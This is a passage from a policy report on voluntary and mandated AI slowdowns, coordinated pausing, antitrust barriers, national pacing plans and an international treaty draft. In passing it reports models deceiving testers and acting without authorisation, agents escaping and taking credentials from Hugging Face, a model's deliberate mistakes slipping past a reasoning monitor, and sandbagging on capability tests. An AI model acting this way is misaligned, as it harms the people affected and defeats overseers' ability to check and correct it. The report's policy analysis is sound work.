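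| GPT-6.1 Astra | Deception and unauthorised actions in tests | Cancelled; replaced by the end of November | Work on later models | A planned October launch | None published |
| Anthropic's pretraining delay | General speed of progress | At least six weeks | Safety work | A later next model | None published, though evaluators have access |
| Anthropic's research wait | A new model | 14 days | Checks before the model helps with research | Slower research | None published, though evaluators have access |

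### The case for voluntary action

Companies have acted voluntarily before laws were in place. Anthropic's original framework predates California's law by more than two years, and the law required companies to publish the kind of document that several had already written. OpenAI stopped training in the same month that it discovered the Hugging Face attack. The US still has no law designed to let the government order such a pause.

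A company can also try a method that legislators would not think of, and drop it if it fails. Anthropic's 24-hour check on Mythos Preview was one such experiment, and the company publicly reported what the check had missed. If Congress had written that check into law in 2025, every developer might now be spending a day on a procedure that doesn't work very well, and Congress would have to pass a new law to lengthen it.

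Amodei mainly argues that good practice spreads between companies, which he calls the Race to the Top. He gives recruitment as an example. When people choose Anthropic because of one of its safety practices, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down, and he says those companies almost always become more interested in the practice. The early history of safety frameworks fits his account, since OpenAI published one three months after Anthropic, and Google DeepMind followed in May 2024.

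Companies also seem to copy one another's escape clauses. Anthropic wrote in October 2024 that it might lower its safeguards because of a rival. Google DeepMind made its own measures depend partly on other companies in February 2025, and OpenAI added its clause that April. Each company may have reached the idea independently, since they face the same pressure. But if companies do imitate one another's exceptions, imitation is not much of a safeguard. Amodei also admits that the Race to the Top works best for the company in the lead, and that being in the lead speeds up the whole field.

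### The case against relying on it

The strongest objection is that companies may pause too late. OpenAI's two pauses and its cancellation came after models had misbehaved, and both pauses came after models had escaped. Nobody can take back the credentials and private data that the agents took from Hugging Face. Anthropic's delays of Mythos Preview and of its next model show that a company can wait before harm occurs. But it delayed Mythos Preview because of a danger to outsiders that a few weeks of software repairs could reduce. Misalignment may take much longer to address, and a company that waits for years by itself will soon lose its lead.

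The people who decide whether to pause are also under pressure to continue. On the day Brockman signed the accord, The New York Times reported that OpenAI's executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before its models began to hack outside systems. Anthropic's leaked prospectus for investors, as Basu describes it, warned of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" and laid out a path to a valuation above $2 trillion. Even if the warning is sincere, shareholders who bought at a price based on rapid growth will not welcome a long pause, even though Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, whose directors can weigh other goals against profit.

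A promise can also make a law less likely. Sacks cited the accord as proof that the companies had taken responsibility, and Senator Cruz blocked Warner's 45-day review window the same day the leaders signed it. There's no evidence that the accord caused his objection. Still, a senator who opposes regulation can now point to a signed document with four layers of controls, and most voters won't check what its wording commits the companies to. However, the signatories themselves wrote that it might eventually make sense to turn the steps into law.

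A company's pause can still be useful while legislators debate. The maintainers who repaired their software before GPT-5.6 appeared benefited from the extra weeks. But a company's promise is a poor basis for anyone else's plans, because the company can shorten the delay without asking the people who were relying on it.

| | Companies' promises | Binding rules |
|---|---|---|
| Speed of adoption | Days or weeks; OpenAI paused training in the month of the Hugging Face attack | Months or years; most of the SAFE AI Act would take effect 18 months after it became law |
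| Flexibility | The company can fix a bad rule immediately, or weaken a good one | Changes need a legal procedure and sometimes a new law |
| Coverage of rivals | Only companies that sign; the accord has six | Every developer above the threshold that the government can reach |
| Outside checking | By testers whom the company invites, often with no duty to publish | The law can guarantee access and regular reports |
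| What happens on breach | Bad publicity and perhaps the loss of staff or customers; a penalty only where a law such as SB 53 enforces the promise | Fines, and in some bills an order to stop using the model |

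## Could rival companies slow down together?

A company whose leaders want a slower race may still refuse to slow down alone. If its rivals carry on, it loses customers and staff, and the dangerous models arrive almost as soon as they would have anyway. Anthropic argued in June that a pause by one company "would change who the front-runner is" and do little else. *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (Felstead, 2026) reports that Anthropic expected to pause if the other leading developers verifiably did so too. Investors add to the pressure to keep going. Axios reported in July that roughly 40% of the stock market was tied to expectations about AI.

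### A two-company example

Suppose two companies each have a new model and must choose between waiting 90 days and racing. The figures here are invented. If both companies make the same choice, each earns $6 billion. If only one races, it earns $10 billion and the other earns $2 billion. Racing also risks a serious accident that would hurt both companies, whichever caused it. Each company's leaders count that risk as a $3 billion cost if either company races.

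| The company's choice | Result if the rival waits | Result if the rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Wait | $6 billion | −$1 billion |
| Race | $7 billion | $3 billion |

Each company does better by racing, whatever its rival does, so both race and end up with $3 billion each. They would have had $6 billion each if both had waited. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. A promise from the rival to wait doesn't help, because a company that believes the promise still does better by racing.

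A $5 billion fine for racing would solve the problem, because each company would then earn more by waiting, whether its rival waited or raced. A $2 billion fine would work only if the companies trusted each other to wait. With the smaller fine, a company would earn $5 billion by racing against a rival that waited, less than the $6 billion it would earn by also waiting, but it would still race if it expected its rival to race.

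Reliable checks for cheating help here only if the rival can respond when cheating is found. Suppose the profits and the risk build up evenly over the 90 days, and the rival starts racing as soon as it discovers the cheating. A company that cheats from the first day then gains only if it stays hidden for more than 67 days. It could still gain by cheating in the last few weeks, when the rival has little time to respond, so a pause with a fixed end date also needs a penalty for cheating.

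Now suppose the leaders are more afraid of an accident and count the risk as $5 billion.

| The company's choice | Result if the rival waits | Result if the rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Wait | $6 billion | −$3 billion |
| Race | $5 billion | $1 billion |

Each company would now wait if it were sure the other would. But it has a lot to lose if it's wrong, so it needs to be more than 80% confident that the other will wait. A reliable check could provide that confidence without any fine. A $2 billion fine would lower the confidence needed to 40%. Confidence is harder to reach with more companies. If a company had four rivals, and any one of them could spoil the wait by racing, each rival would have to be about 95% likely to wait.

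Anthropic's June statement fits the second table. But a company in the situation shown in the first table would have reason to say the same thing, because it also gains if its rivals stop. Rivals would need to know what was happening inside the company to tell which table described it.

The example also assumes that the second company to race adds no danger. If each racing company added $5 billion of risk, a company would do better to wait even if its rival raced. So a developer that says it is pointless to wait alone is assuming that its own model would add little to the danger. This assumption, like the clauses about rivals in companies' frameworks, is more plausible for misuse than for misalignment.

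### Coordinated pausing

The most developed plan for a joint stop dates from 2023. Alaga and Schuett, in *Coordinated pausing*, proposed that one developer's failed test should stop similar work everywhere:

1. Testers examine frontier models for dangerous capabilities.
2. If a model fails, its developer stops training it, stops developing and releasing similar models, and restricts access to similar models already in use. It also stops publishing related research.
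3. The other developers learn of the failure and do the same with their own similar models.
4. The developer isolates the model, finds out why it failed, and adds safeguards. An auditor may help.
5. Work resumes only when the model meets a safety threshold, which could be stricter than the one it failed.

This pause would start only when somebody found a danger, unlike the six-month pause that campaigners requested in 2023. The plan doesn't specify how dangerous a model must be to fail, or how similar another model must be for the pause to cover it. Developers would argue about both, partly because a broad definition of "similar" could stop most frontier work.

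Alaga and Schuett describe four versions, which differ mainly in who can make a developer stop.

| Version | Who enforces the pause | Who decides when work resumes | Nearest case in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public pressure | Nobody | Each developer | OpenAI's two training pauses |
| Mutual agreement | The other developers, through penalties in a contract | The developers together | Endorsements of pacing in September, without a contract |
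| Shared auditor | The auditor | The auditor | AISI's tests of models from several companies |
| Legal duty | A regulator | The regulator | The US government's restrictions in June |

Public pressure did help information spread between companies, since OpenAI's disclosure in July prompted Anthropic to search its own tests. But step 3 would require rivals to stop developing similar models while OpenAI made its repairs, and none seems to have done so. When OpenAI cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra, other developers had no published outside tests to compare their own models against.

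No mutual agreement with penalties has appeared. The shared ceilings OpenAI proposed in November would need one, or at least a promise that rivals could check was being kept. Alaga and Schuett doubted that developers would sign a contract with penalties, and pointed out that a company could break it and pay the penalty.

Alaga and Schuett thought a shared auditor offered the best balance between what would work and what companies might accept. In 2023 they knew of only one organisation that could do the job, ARC Evals (now METR). By 2026 AISI and Apollo were also testing models from competing developers. AISI's July exercise, in which models from two rivals attacked real targets, gave it the evidence a shared auditor would need, but no contract obliged either developer to stop. The exercise also confirmed their warning that a careless auditor could cause harm by drawing out dangerous behaviour.

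The government's actions in June came closest to a legal duty. Anthropic and OpenAI had to hold back models at the same time, without any agreement between them, but both could keep developing their next models. The FRONTIER Act's emergency orders would cover development, but an order against one company's model would not automatically apply to a competitor's similar model.

### Why a joint delay may be illegal

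Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main US antitrust law, forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts judge most agreements by the "rule of reason", weighing their benefits to competition against their harm to it. But when competitors agree to limit output, courts usually condemn the agreement without considering their reasons. A joint pause looks a lot like an agreement to limit output, because competitors would be agreeing to stop developing and selling new products.

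A safety motive may not make such an agreement legal. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), an engineers' society defended its ban on competitive bidding by arguing that price competition would endanger the public. The Supreme Court called this "a frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act". Felstead thinks judges might be more lenient about AI, since a catastrophe would mostly hurt people who had no part in the deal. But a company's lawyers have to consider the risk of years in court and triple damages. He also points out that the features that would make a pause work, such as firm commitments, inspections and penalties for cheating, would help prove that an illegal agreement existed.

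Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union prohibits agreements that restrict competition, expressly including those that limit technical development. In 2021 the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW €875 million for agreeing with Daimler not to compete on cleaning diesel exhaust better than the law required. AI developers slowing down for safety would have a better motive. The treaty exempts some agreements that promote technical progress, but only if they don't eliminate competition in much of the market, and a pause that included every leading developer would have trouble meeting that condition. An exemption from Congress would not protect the companies in Europe.

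The first lawsuit came six days after Amodei's September essay, when four subscribers to AI services sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Musk's SpaceXAI in a federal court in California. Stan (2026), in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*, reports that their complaint relies almost entirely on public statements and describes a deal "proposed in public, accepted in public, and confirmed in public". The subscribers say a slowdown reduces the value of what they pay for. They do not object to a company slowing down by itself, according to Huamani (2026), in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*.

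The plaintiffs' claim looks weak where it relies on the leaders' endorsements, because the essay gave no figure for the pace and new models kept coming out that autumn. It is more awkward for the companies that Chris Lehane, OpenAI's policy chief, said OpenAI had already been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks, though that could have been ordinary safety work. If the case goes ahead, the plaintiffs can ask for the records.

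### Lawful ways to coordinate

Companies can already do some of this work together. Miller, in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, argues that existing law leaves more room for it than the debate about exemptions suggests. A shared standard for testing models, written by a body that any developer can join, is probably the easiest form of cooperation to defend. Each company would still set its own release date. In a U.S. Chamber of Commerce panel, *AI & Antitrust* (2026), one antitrust expert suggested a standards organisation for this. Another warned that industries have long used safety as a cover for standards that restrict competition.

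A neutral auditor carries more antitrust risk if its findings oblige competitors to stop. Alaga and Schuett, who say they are not antitrust experts, expected separate contracts with a third party to avoid the problem. Felstead considers this easier to defend than a direct pact, but notes that one company's failed test would still hold back another's products. The auditor could reduce the risk by reporting the danger and letting each developer decide what to do, but each company would then lose the assurance it needs in the two-company example.

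Companies can also ask enforcers for advice in advance. The Justice Department issues business review letters, which state whether the department currently intends to challenge a plan, and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) gives advisory opinions. Just Security says these procedures often take months, which is too slow for companies responding to an urgent danger. Even a favourable letter would not prevent a private lawsuit.

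General guidance would be faster to use once it existed. The two agencies withdrew their guidelines on cooperation between competitors in December 2024 and asked in February 2026 what should replace them, according to Arnold & Porter's *Antitrust Agency Insights* (2026). The Competitive Enterprise Institute (2026), a free-market think tank, asked the agencies to cover AI safety. The International Center for Law & Economics' *ICLE Comments on DOJ/FTC Guidance on Business Collaborations* proposes protecting collaborations whose members together hold no more than 20% of the market, or 25% for joint research. That might help a few small developers, but the leading developers' combined share would almost certainly be too large.

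Only Congress could give firm protection against both federal enforcers and private lawsuits. An article in Lawfare suggests copying the antitrust exemption for companies that share information about cyber threats, but a joint delay would go much further than sharing information. In September, Amodei asked for a "narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations", as quoted in the Associated Press' *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026). Rivals could use such a waiver to discuss a slower pace, but it too might not let them agree on one.

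The request drew criticism in Washington. FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson, giving his personal opinion, said that "everyone should be deeply suspicious" of companies that want both new regulation and an antitrust exemption (Godoy, 2026, *FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*). Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* later reported that companies had asked Congress and regulators for a broad exemption that would cover a coordinated slowdown.

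A law that required every developer to wait would avoid most of the antitrust problem, because companies that obey a legal duty are not conspiring. It could also provide for the inspections and fines that make waiting the better choice in the example. Felstead calls this the cleanest solution, though he doesn't expect it soon. Until Congress acts, developers can share test methods and warnings, but each would have to decide whether to wait without the binding promises that could make them trust one another.

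### Outsiders and the fear of a cartel

Smaller developers might welcome a joint delay at first because it would give them time to catch up. The leaders would then want to bind them too, perhaps to thresholds they had no part in setting. Alaga and Schuett suggest that cloud companies could enforce a pause by restricting access to computing power. But the cloud providers Google, Amazon and Microsoft also develop AI models, so cutting off a startup that refused to join their pause would look like a boycott of a competitor. Alaga and Schuett themselves warn against retaliating against developers that stay out.

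Under Alaga and Schuett's proposal, open-weight developers would have to stop publishing the weights of their frontier models, because participants must be able to restrict access if a similar model fails a test. Foreign companies could stay outside the agreement and sell to customers waiting for the participants' models. In 2023, Alaga and Schuett thought Chinese companies had little incentive to build frontier language models, but Kimi K3 and similar models have since undermined that view.

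A joint delay can also be profitable for the companies that take part. If four companies agreed to release new models every six months instead of every three, they could postpone some spending and keep charging for the old models. The leader would also keep its lead for longer. A trailing company might want a pause to catch up, and could exaggerate a danger to get one. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the request for an exemption "a ruse" and want a formal structure for any safety talks.

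Alaga and Schuett propose tests that other researchers can examine, and protection for whistleblowers who report that a pause was triggered dishonestly. They also advise developers to send warnings through a third party, keep commercially sensitive information to themselves, and avoid any limits on price or output that would let them profit. The last condition is hard to meet, because a pause limits output by design. Congress could make collusion less attractive by letting a regulator decide when a pause starts and ends, and by forbidding the companies to discuss prices or customers. It could also make any exemption expire after a year or two, and require the companies to show that they had used the time for safety work before getting another.

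## What would a slowdown in one country require?

A government can order every developer in its territory to slow down, so none has to fear that a domestic rival will get ahead. But the order doesn't bind developers abroad. A national slowdown therefore needs limits that inspectors can check, and it has to achieve something before foreign rivals catch up.

### The AI Futures plan

The most detailed plan for the United States is the AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, which appeared in August 2026, about a week after the employees' letter. It has four options:

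1. A temporary pause. Companies spend all their computing power on running existing models for outside customers.
2. Two minimum shares. Companies spend at least 70% of their computing power on outside customers and at least 25% on safety research that they publish. That leaves 5% for making models more capable.
3. An age limit. Companies may use an AI model in their research only if it finished training at least nine months earlier.
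4. A cap on risk. Outside assessors estimate how likely each company is to cause an existential catastrophe, and the company has to stay below a set level, such as 1% a month.

The government would start with the pause, which is the easiest to enforce, and then replace it with either the minimum shares or the age limit. The risk cap would come last because it needs the most preparation.

Safety research would have to be public because much research serves both safety and capabilities, and AI Futures doubts that a regulator could tell the two apart. Auditors would only check that a company had published its code and results. A company that used this computing power to build a better model would pay the full cost and share the benefit with all its competitors. But companies may keep their production code out of experiments they have to publish, which would make the research less relevant. AI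 Futures would allow some exceptions and start with a share of about 5%.

Companies would also have to promise not to buy AI-generated data or train on their customers' data. Otherwise a friendly customer could do the research for them and send back the results.

The minimum shares would greatly change these companies. According to the Institute for Progress, a technology policy think tank, leading developers now use more computing power to develop new models than to serve the public. If development takes half of a company's computing power today, a 5% limit would cut it tenfold. But the limit would weaken as companies bought more chips. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that the AI computing capacity added each quarter has been growing about 2.5-fold a year. If a company's total grew that fast, after two and a half years 5% of it would equal the amount the company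 uses for development today.

AI Futures therefore proposes that the government measure capability and adjust the shares in response. It suggests using the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one score, along with some private tests that developers can't prepare for. Epoch AI, the research group behind the index, found that the top score has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024. A regulator that wanted to halve that pace could tighten the shares whenever the top score, counting unreleased models, rose by more than seven points in a year.

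A company could train its models to do badly on these tests. AI Futures thinks auditors could probably detect this by giving a model extra training on research tasks and by having other AI systems review how the company trained it. That may be optimistic, since OpenAI's monitor rarely caught Astra's deliberate mistakes. But that monitor read the model's reasoning, and extra training is probably a stronger check.

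The federal government would set the limits, and embedded evaluators would check compliance. AI Futures believes the government could impose a pause today with almost no preparation, although some of the other options may need an act of Congress. Its members disagree about whether aggressive limits would help yet, but they all want them by the time AI can fully automate software engineering. Their median forecasts for that range from 2027 to 2030. They also want to try milder limits now.

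The risk cap shows how much this plan depends on guesswork. In AI Futures' example, development at full speed carries a 75% chance that AI irreversibly takes over. A well-run cap reduces that to about 40% while the United States stays ahead of China. With three leading companies, the group calculates that each could run a risk of roughly 1% a month. That works for 18 months, over which their combined risk reaches 42%. But a slowdown is meant to make the period longer, and after 30 months at the same rate the combined risk would be 60%, so the monthly limit would have to fall as the slowdown went on.

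AI Futures also warns that a risk cap is easier to abuse than a minimum share of computing power. Officials could pressure assessors to give a company they dislike a bad score, whereas the minimum share is the same for every company.

### Other levers

Governments could instead cap the computing power used to train any one model, but a fixed cap soon becomes too loose. CNAS, a security think tank, projected some years ago that the cost of training a model to a given level would fall about a thousandfold in five years, or about fourfold each year. At that rate, a developer whose planned model needed twice the permitted computing power would have to wait only about six months.

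A limit on automated research acts more directly on the loop that worries Amodei. AI Futures' age limit would in effect make developers wait nine months before using a new model for AI research. The group expects this to slow progress less than the minimum shares would at first, but more later. That order is better because extra time is most valuable when models are most dangerous. But auditors would have to decide whether each use of a model counted as AI research, which is harder than adding up chip hours.

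The Institute for Progress proposes that the government wait for evidence before imposing any limit. The government would first specify which kinds of automated research are dangerous and at what level. It would push a company to move staff and computing power to safety research or useful applications only if the company passed that level. People who doubt that AI will speed up its own development could accept this, because they expect that no company would reach that level. The main difficulty is agreeing on the level in time.

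Limits on how companies use their own models internally would address a different problem. Fist and Khan, both at the institute, worry that if progress speeds up, a company's early access to its own best models could give it a large advantage in hacking or persuasion. But developers also use their newest models to supervise other models, so a strict limit would hamper safety work, and companies could easily use an exception for safety work to cover other work.

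A slowdown may be pointless without better protection of model weights, though that protection doesn't itself slow anyone down. The Institute for Progress says AI companies can't currently stop a well-resourced state from stealing their weights. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025) cites a finding by the research organisation RAND that stopping such theft may be impossible without government help. RAND has also estimated that a data centre secure enough to try would cost $37–50 million for a trial version and $277–345 million for a full one.

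### Delaying a release and slowing progress

A delay before release doesn't necessarily slow development. Suppose a developer completes a new generation of models every 120 days, and each is better than the last by the same amount. A 30-day review moves every release back by 30 days, but the developer works on the next model during the review, so the public still gets a new one every 120 days.

If researchers need the new model to build its successor, a research wait delays the start of the next 120 days of work. A 60-day wait therefore stretches the cycle to 180 days. The table shows the day each model could reach the public if only the review delays its release.

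| Rule | First model | Second model | Third model | Delay by the third | Delay by the sixth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No delay | 120 | 240 | 360 | 0 days | 0 days |
| 30-day review before release | 150 | 270 | 390 | 30 days | 30 days |
| 14-day research wait, new model essential | 120 | 254 | 388 | 28 days | 70 days |
| 60-day research wait, new model essential | 120 | 300 | 480 | 120 days | 300 days |
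| 90-day research wait, new model essential | 120 | 330 | 540 | 180 days | 450 days |
| 60-day research wait, old model gives 80% of the speed | 120 | 252 | 384 | 24 days | 60 days |

If research can't continue without the new model, a 60-day wait cuts the pace from three generations a year to two, and a 90-day wait cuts it to about 1.7. But researchers would carry on with the previous model, as in the last row. If that model lets them work at 80% of full speed, a 60-day wait delays each generation by only 12 days.

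The last row is probably closer to the truth. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) tested the proposal in AI Futures' own model of how AI might speed up AI development. In the model, a 60-day wait delayed superintelligence by about four months, and Anthropic's 14-day version by 37 days. The effect is small because the best AI already in use is only slightly worse than the new one. In September, Amodei hoped to gain "an extra year or two", which his research wait would not provide by itself.

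A fixed wait becomes stricter as progress accelerates. If a company completed a new generation of models every month, a 60-day wait would keep its researchers two generations behind. The nine-month age limit already has that effect when a company completes three generations a year.

If the developer released the model during the research wait, foreign competitors who got hold of an account could use it in their research before the developer's own staff could. A law could prevent this by delaying the release as well, but customers would then have to wait too.

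### How long is the lead?

On 3 December, the best open-weight model was Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) looked up the first day on which a publicly available closed model matched each open-weight model's score. For Kimi K3.1 Pro, that was 93 days before 3 December. The gap was 64 days when Moonshot published the weights in November, and it grows by a day every day until a better open-weight model appears.

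The stricter version of the 60-day research wait would delay the leader by a total of 120 days by the third model, which is more than its 93-day lead. The milder version would delay it by 12 days per generation, so the lead would last almost eight generations, or nearly three years. Both calculations assume that the rival keeps moving at its present speed.

Other measurements give different leads. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* collects several of Epoch's own measurements. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* and AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* both cover hacking. *How far behind are open models?* compares results on 17 tests, some of them private.

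| Source | What it compares | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| Raschka, December 2026 | General ability of publicly available models | 93 days |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | General ability, average since January | 4 months |
| Barry, October 2026 | Hacking | 6–7 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | Hacking | 4–7 months, down from 6–10 in 2025 |
| Institute for Progress, 2026 | Chinese and open-weight models, from past trends | About 8 months |
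| *How far behind are open models?* | Public tests | 4–6 months |
| *How far behind are open models?* | Private tests | 8–10 months |

The longer gap on private tests suggests that some open-weight models do unusually well on questions their developers could have seen. The gap also depends on which index is used. Willison (2026), in *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*, noted that Kimi ranked ahead of GPT-6 Astra and behind only one closed model on another index from the same testing company. Converting points into months is uncertain too. Epoch AI equates its four-month gap with eight points on its index, but at 14 points a year, gaining eight points would take nearly seven months.

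These figures don't cover unreleased models, and both American and Chinese developers may be further ahead than their products suggest. Maier (2026), in *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, reports that Moonshot reduced the model's ability to write working exploits before publishing it, so the company may have had an unreleased version that was better at hacking. The scores also don't show how many copies of a model a country can run. A rival with an equally good model but a tenth of the chips could run far fewer copies to do AI research.

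### Copying, theft and chips

The Institute for Progress estimates that the United States has about ten times as much AI computing power as China, and that this produces its lead of roughly eight months. Tighter controls on chips and chipmaking equipment could raise the ratio to more than 100 to one and add several months to the lead. Stopping distillation, in which a developer trains its model on the outputs of another developer's model, might add another seven months. In the best case the lead could exceed two years, which would leave much more time for a slowdown.

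The controls currently have gaps. American and allied companies produce 50–100 times as much AI computing power as China does, but Chinese developers also buy approved American chips, smuggle others and rent computing power abroad. The White House says Moonshot trained Kimi K3 on advanced Nvidia chips in Thailand. Domestic supply would not replace these sources soon. The Decoder reports an estimate, cited by Anthropic, that the Chinese chipmaker Huawei's total computing capacity will be only 4% of Nvidia's in 2026 and 2% in 2027.

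The seven-month figure for distillation is less certain. It comes from the American industry, which has an interest in blaming its rivals' success on copying. The Chinese commentator 佘 (2026), in *国模沉寂两个月，Kimi K3.1 Pro挽尊了吗？*, points out that Kimi kept improving after American companies strengthened their defences against distillation. Interconnects' *GLM-5.3* attributes the progress of another Chinese developer, Z.ai, to its being very good at its work. Moonshot, which makes Kimi, could have collected outputs before the defences went up, so its new model doesn't settle the matter, but copying probably doesn't explain all of the Chinese developers' progress.

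If copying does matter, a slowdown in the United States would also slow China, because there would be less to copy. AI Futures puts the raw American lead at four to eight months but thinks China would need about a year to catch up if American developers stopped. Theft would have the opposite effect, because the thief would immediately match the stolen model's developer, however large the gap on benchmarks had been.

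### Would less careful rivals win?

When the government held back Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 in June, David Sacks warned that the country would abandon its pro-innovation strategy "at our peril", according to Axios' *AI access fight divides Trump's tech allies*. The article also said that Chinese systems had already matched the best American ones on cybersecurity. AISI's July tests suggest they had not, but the worry about careless rivals has some basis.

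In August, Z.ai announced GLM-5.3, an open-weight model with strong hacking skills. According to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026), the company at first gave access only to selected security partners. It later released the model generally. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) used simple techniques to get past the model's safeguards 64–100% of the time in simulated tests. They work for Anthropic, a competitor, but AISI had also found that safeguards barely hindered its tests of earlier open-weight models. In December, AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reported that Kimi matched Mythos 5 on three simulated networks, about five months after Mythos 5 came out.

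An American slowdown would not have prevented either release, and a longer one might have let Chinese developers take the lead.

*Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China*, a post on the blog Astral Codex Ten, estimates that the usual safety proposals would reduce US progress by only 1–2%, while the United States has a tenfold advantage over China in computing power. This is a good answer to people who think audits and reports would make the country lose the race. It doesn't apply to AI Futures' minimum shares, which would cut research far more deeply.

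AI Futures also replies that a slowdown isn't permanent. American developers could speed up again if China came close to overtaking them, and in the meantime they could improve their security so that China couldn't simply steal the next model. China might also choose to slow down. This is reasonable, but officials would have to notice in time that a foreign developer was catching up, and the best evidence would be inside companies they can't inspect. AI Futures expects a slowdown to gain only about a year even if everything goes well. Lifland thinks many years are necessary, which is why he regards a national slowdown as only a start.

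### A jump when the limits end

Chips and ideas would pile up during a slowdown. After a one-year pause, a company whose computing power kept growing 2.5-fold a year could begin a training run 2.5 times as large as before. Its researchers would also have a year's worth of untried ideas. Capability could then rise faster than it would have without the pause, just when the extra time for safety work ran out.

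Using the chips to serve customers doesn't remove this danger, because a company could quickly switch them back to training. It could also prepare data during a pause to use afterwards. AI Futures considers the problem less serious for a national slowdown than for an international one, because a national slowdown would be shorter and less would accumulate.

The government could reduce the jump by lifting the limits in steps. If it had restricted development to 5% of a company's computing power, the regulator could allow 10%, test the resulting models, and only then allow 20%. But if the government lifted the limits because China was about to take the lead, it would be under pressure to skip the steps, so the jump is most likely when the country has the least time to deal with it.

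### Late benefits and wasted time

Amodei, whose father died of a disease that became curable a few years later, thinks AI could cure most major diseases within 5–10 years. A slowdown could postpone some of those cures. Fist and Khan reply that a slowdown need not hold back innovation as a whole, because companies could move staff and computing power to scientific tools and to wider use of existing models. That would bring some benefits sooner, but it would not help patients whose cure depends on a stronger model.

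Fist and Khan don't estimate the loss, so as a rough comparison, suppose a one-year delay led to a million deaths. With about eight billion people alive, the delay would still save more lives than were lost, on average, if it lowered the chance of human extinction by more than one in 8,000. AI Futures believes a slowdown could reduce the risk of a takeover by 35 percentage points, so the choice is easy for its members. Someone who thinks the risk is negligible, or that waiting a year wouldn't reduce it, should oppose the delay.

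The financial cost is also uncertain. One venture capitalist told Axios that the restrictions in June were "hugely bearish" for AI companies. But Anthropic's shares rose about 8% in early trading on the day it announced that it would delay training its next model (Parekh, 2026, in *AI*). Investors may just have been relieved that the delay was short.

A year of delay does little good if nobody uses it well. The minimum shares would create most of the extra time while models are still fairly weak, although AI Futures thinks time is most valuable later, when stronger models can help with safety research. A risk cap would let companies move quickly while the danger is low and make them slow down as it grows. But it would reward them for lowering the risk over the next few months, so they might neglect alignment research that takes years to produce results.

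A pause doesn't guarantee controls that work. The ones OpenAI built during its first training pause, which lasted two weeks, failed soon afterwards. Under AI Futures' plan, each company would devote a quarter of its computing power to safety research that anyone could read, so outsiders could judge the results before the government lifted the limits.

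## What would an international pause require, and how could it be checked?

A slowdown in the United States can last only until a foreign developer catches up. If China stopped as well, both countries could wait much longer, but each would need good evidence that the other wasn't secretly continuing development. Planning for an international pause therefore focuses mostly on verification, or how each party can check that the other is keeping the agreement.

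### The fullest draft

Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, wrote out a treaty article by article for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. The United States and China would lead it. They would stop the development of more capable general-purpose AI, perhaps for decades, while people went on using the models that already exist. The text limits training by the number of operations:

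| Training run | Rule |
|---|---|
| Up to 10²² operations | No approval needed |
| 10²² to 10²⁴ | The developer hands over its code and data, uses only approved techniques, and waits for written approval from American and Chinese inspectors |
| Above 10²⁴ | Banned |
| Further training of a model older than the treaty, above 10²³ | Banned |

The ceiling of 10²⁴ is a hundredth of the threshold in California's SB 53. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model near the state of the art in August 2025, used three times as much compute as the ceiling allows. Scher and colleagues set the ceiling low to leave a margin for error. The treaty's technical body could make exceptions for uses such as medicine and self-driving cars.

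The draft measures computing power in H100s, a type of Nvidia AI chip. Any cluster more powerful than 16 H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to be in a declared and monitored data centre. Governments would have 120 days to register these clusters and would update the register at least every 90 days. They would give 14 days' notice before moving AI chips, and a broken chip would count as a working one until inspectors certified that it had been destroyed. Owners could keep their chips and run existing models on them. If inspectors couldn't tell what some chips were doing, the owner would have to switch them off.

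The treaty would also ban research that makes general-purpose AI much more capable or much cheaper to train, along with work on better AI chips. Officials would interview people who used to do such research and keep track of their jobs. The small number of researchers would make this easier, since Scher and colleagues estimate that the top AI companies have only about 5,000. They also point to a centre that gave Soviet weapons scientists peaceful work in the 1990s so that they wouldn't sell their skills.

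Under the draft treaty, a country that suspected another of hiding a project could ask for a challenge inspection. The suspected country would have to open the site within 24 hours, up to 20 times a year. But the inspection needs the consent of every member of the treaty's executive council, which at first means the United States and China, so either could veto an inspection of its own data centres. By contrast, under the Chemical Weapons Convention, from which the draft takes the idea, an inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of the council votes to stop it.

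Members would first respond to a violation with diplomacy and sanctions. They could not sell AI chips to countries outside the treaty. If a violator persisted, members could eventually disable its chips, which would be easier once all the chips were in known places. A mistaken accusation could then lead to an attack on a nuclear power, so the evidence would have to be very strong.

Scher and colleagues accept that neither government is worried enough to sign all this now. They propose starting with transparency and confidence-building measures and adding the limits later. Countries could also register data centres in steps, perhaps declaring those with more than 100,000 H100s in the first ten days and those with more than 10,000 in the next 30. That would match the order in which inspectors can find them, but it would give a cheating country more time to hide the smaller ones.

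The draft has no end date. Governments might lift the limits once alignment researchers had a several-year record of solving the problems they set out to solve and experts agreed that the researchers' methods would work on a superintelligence.

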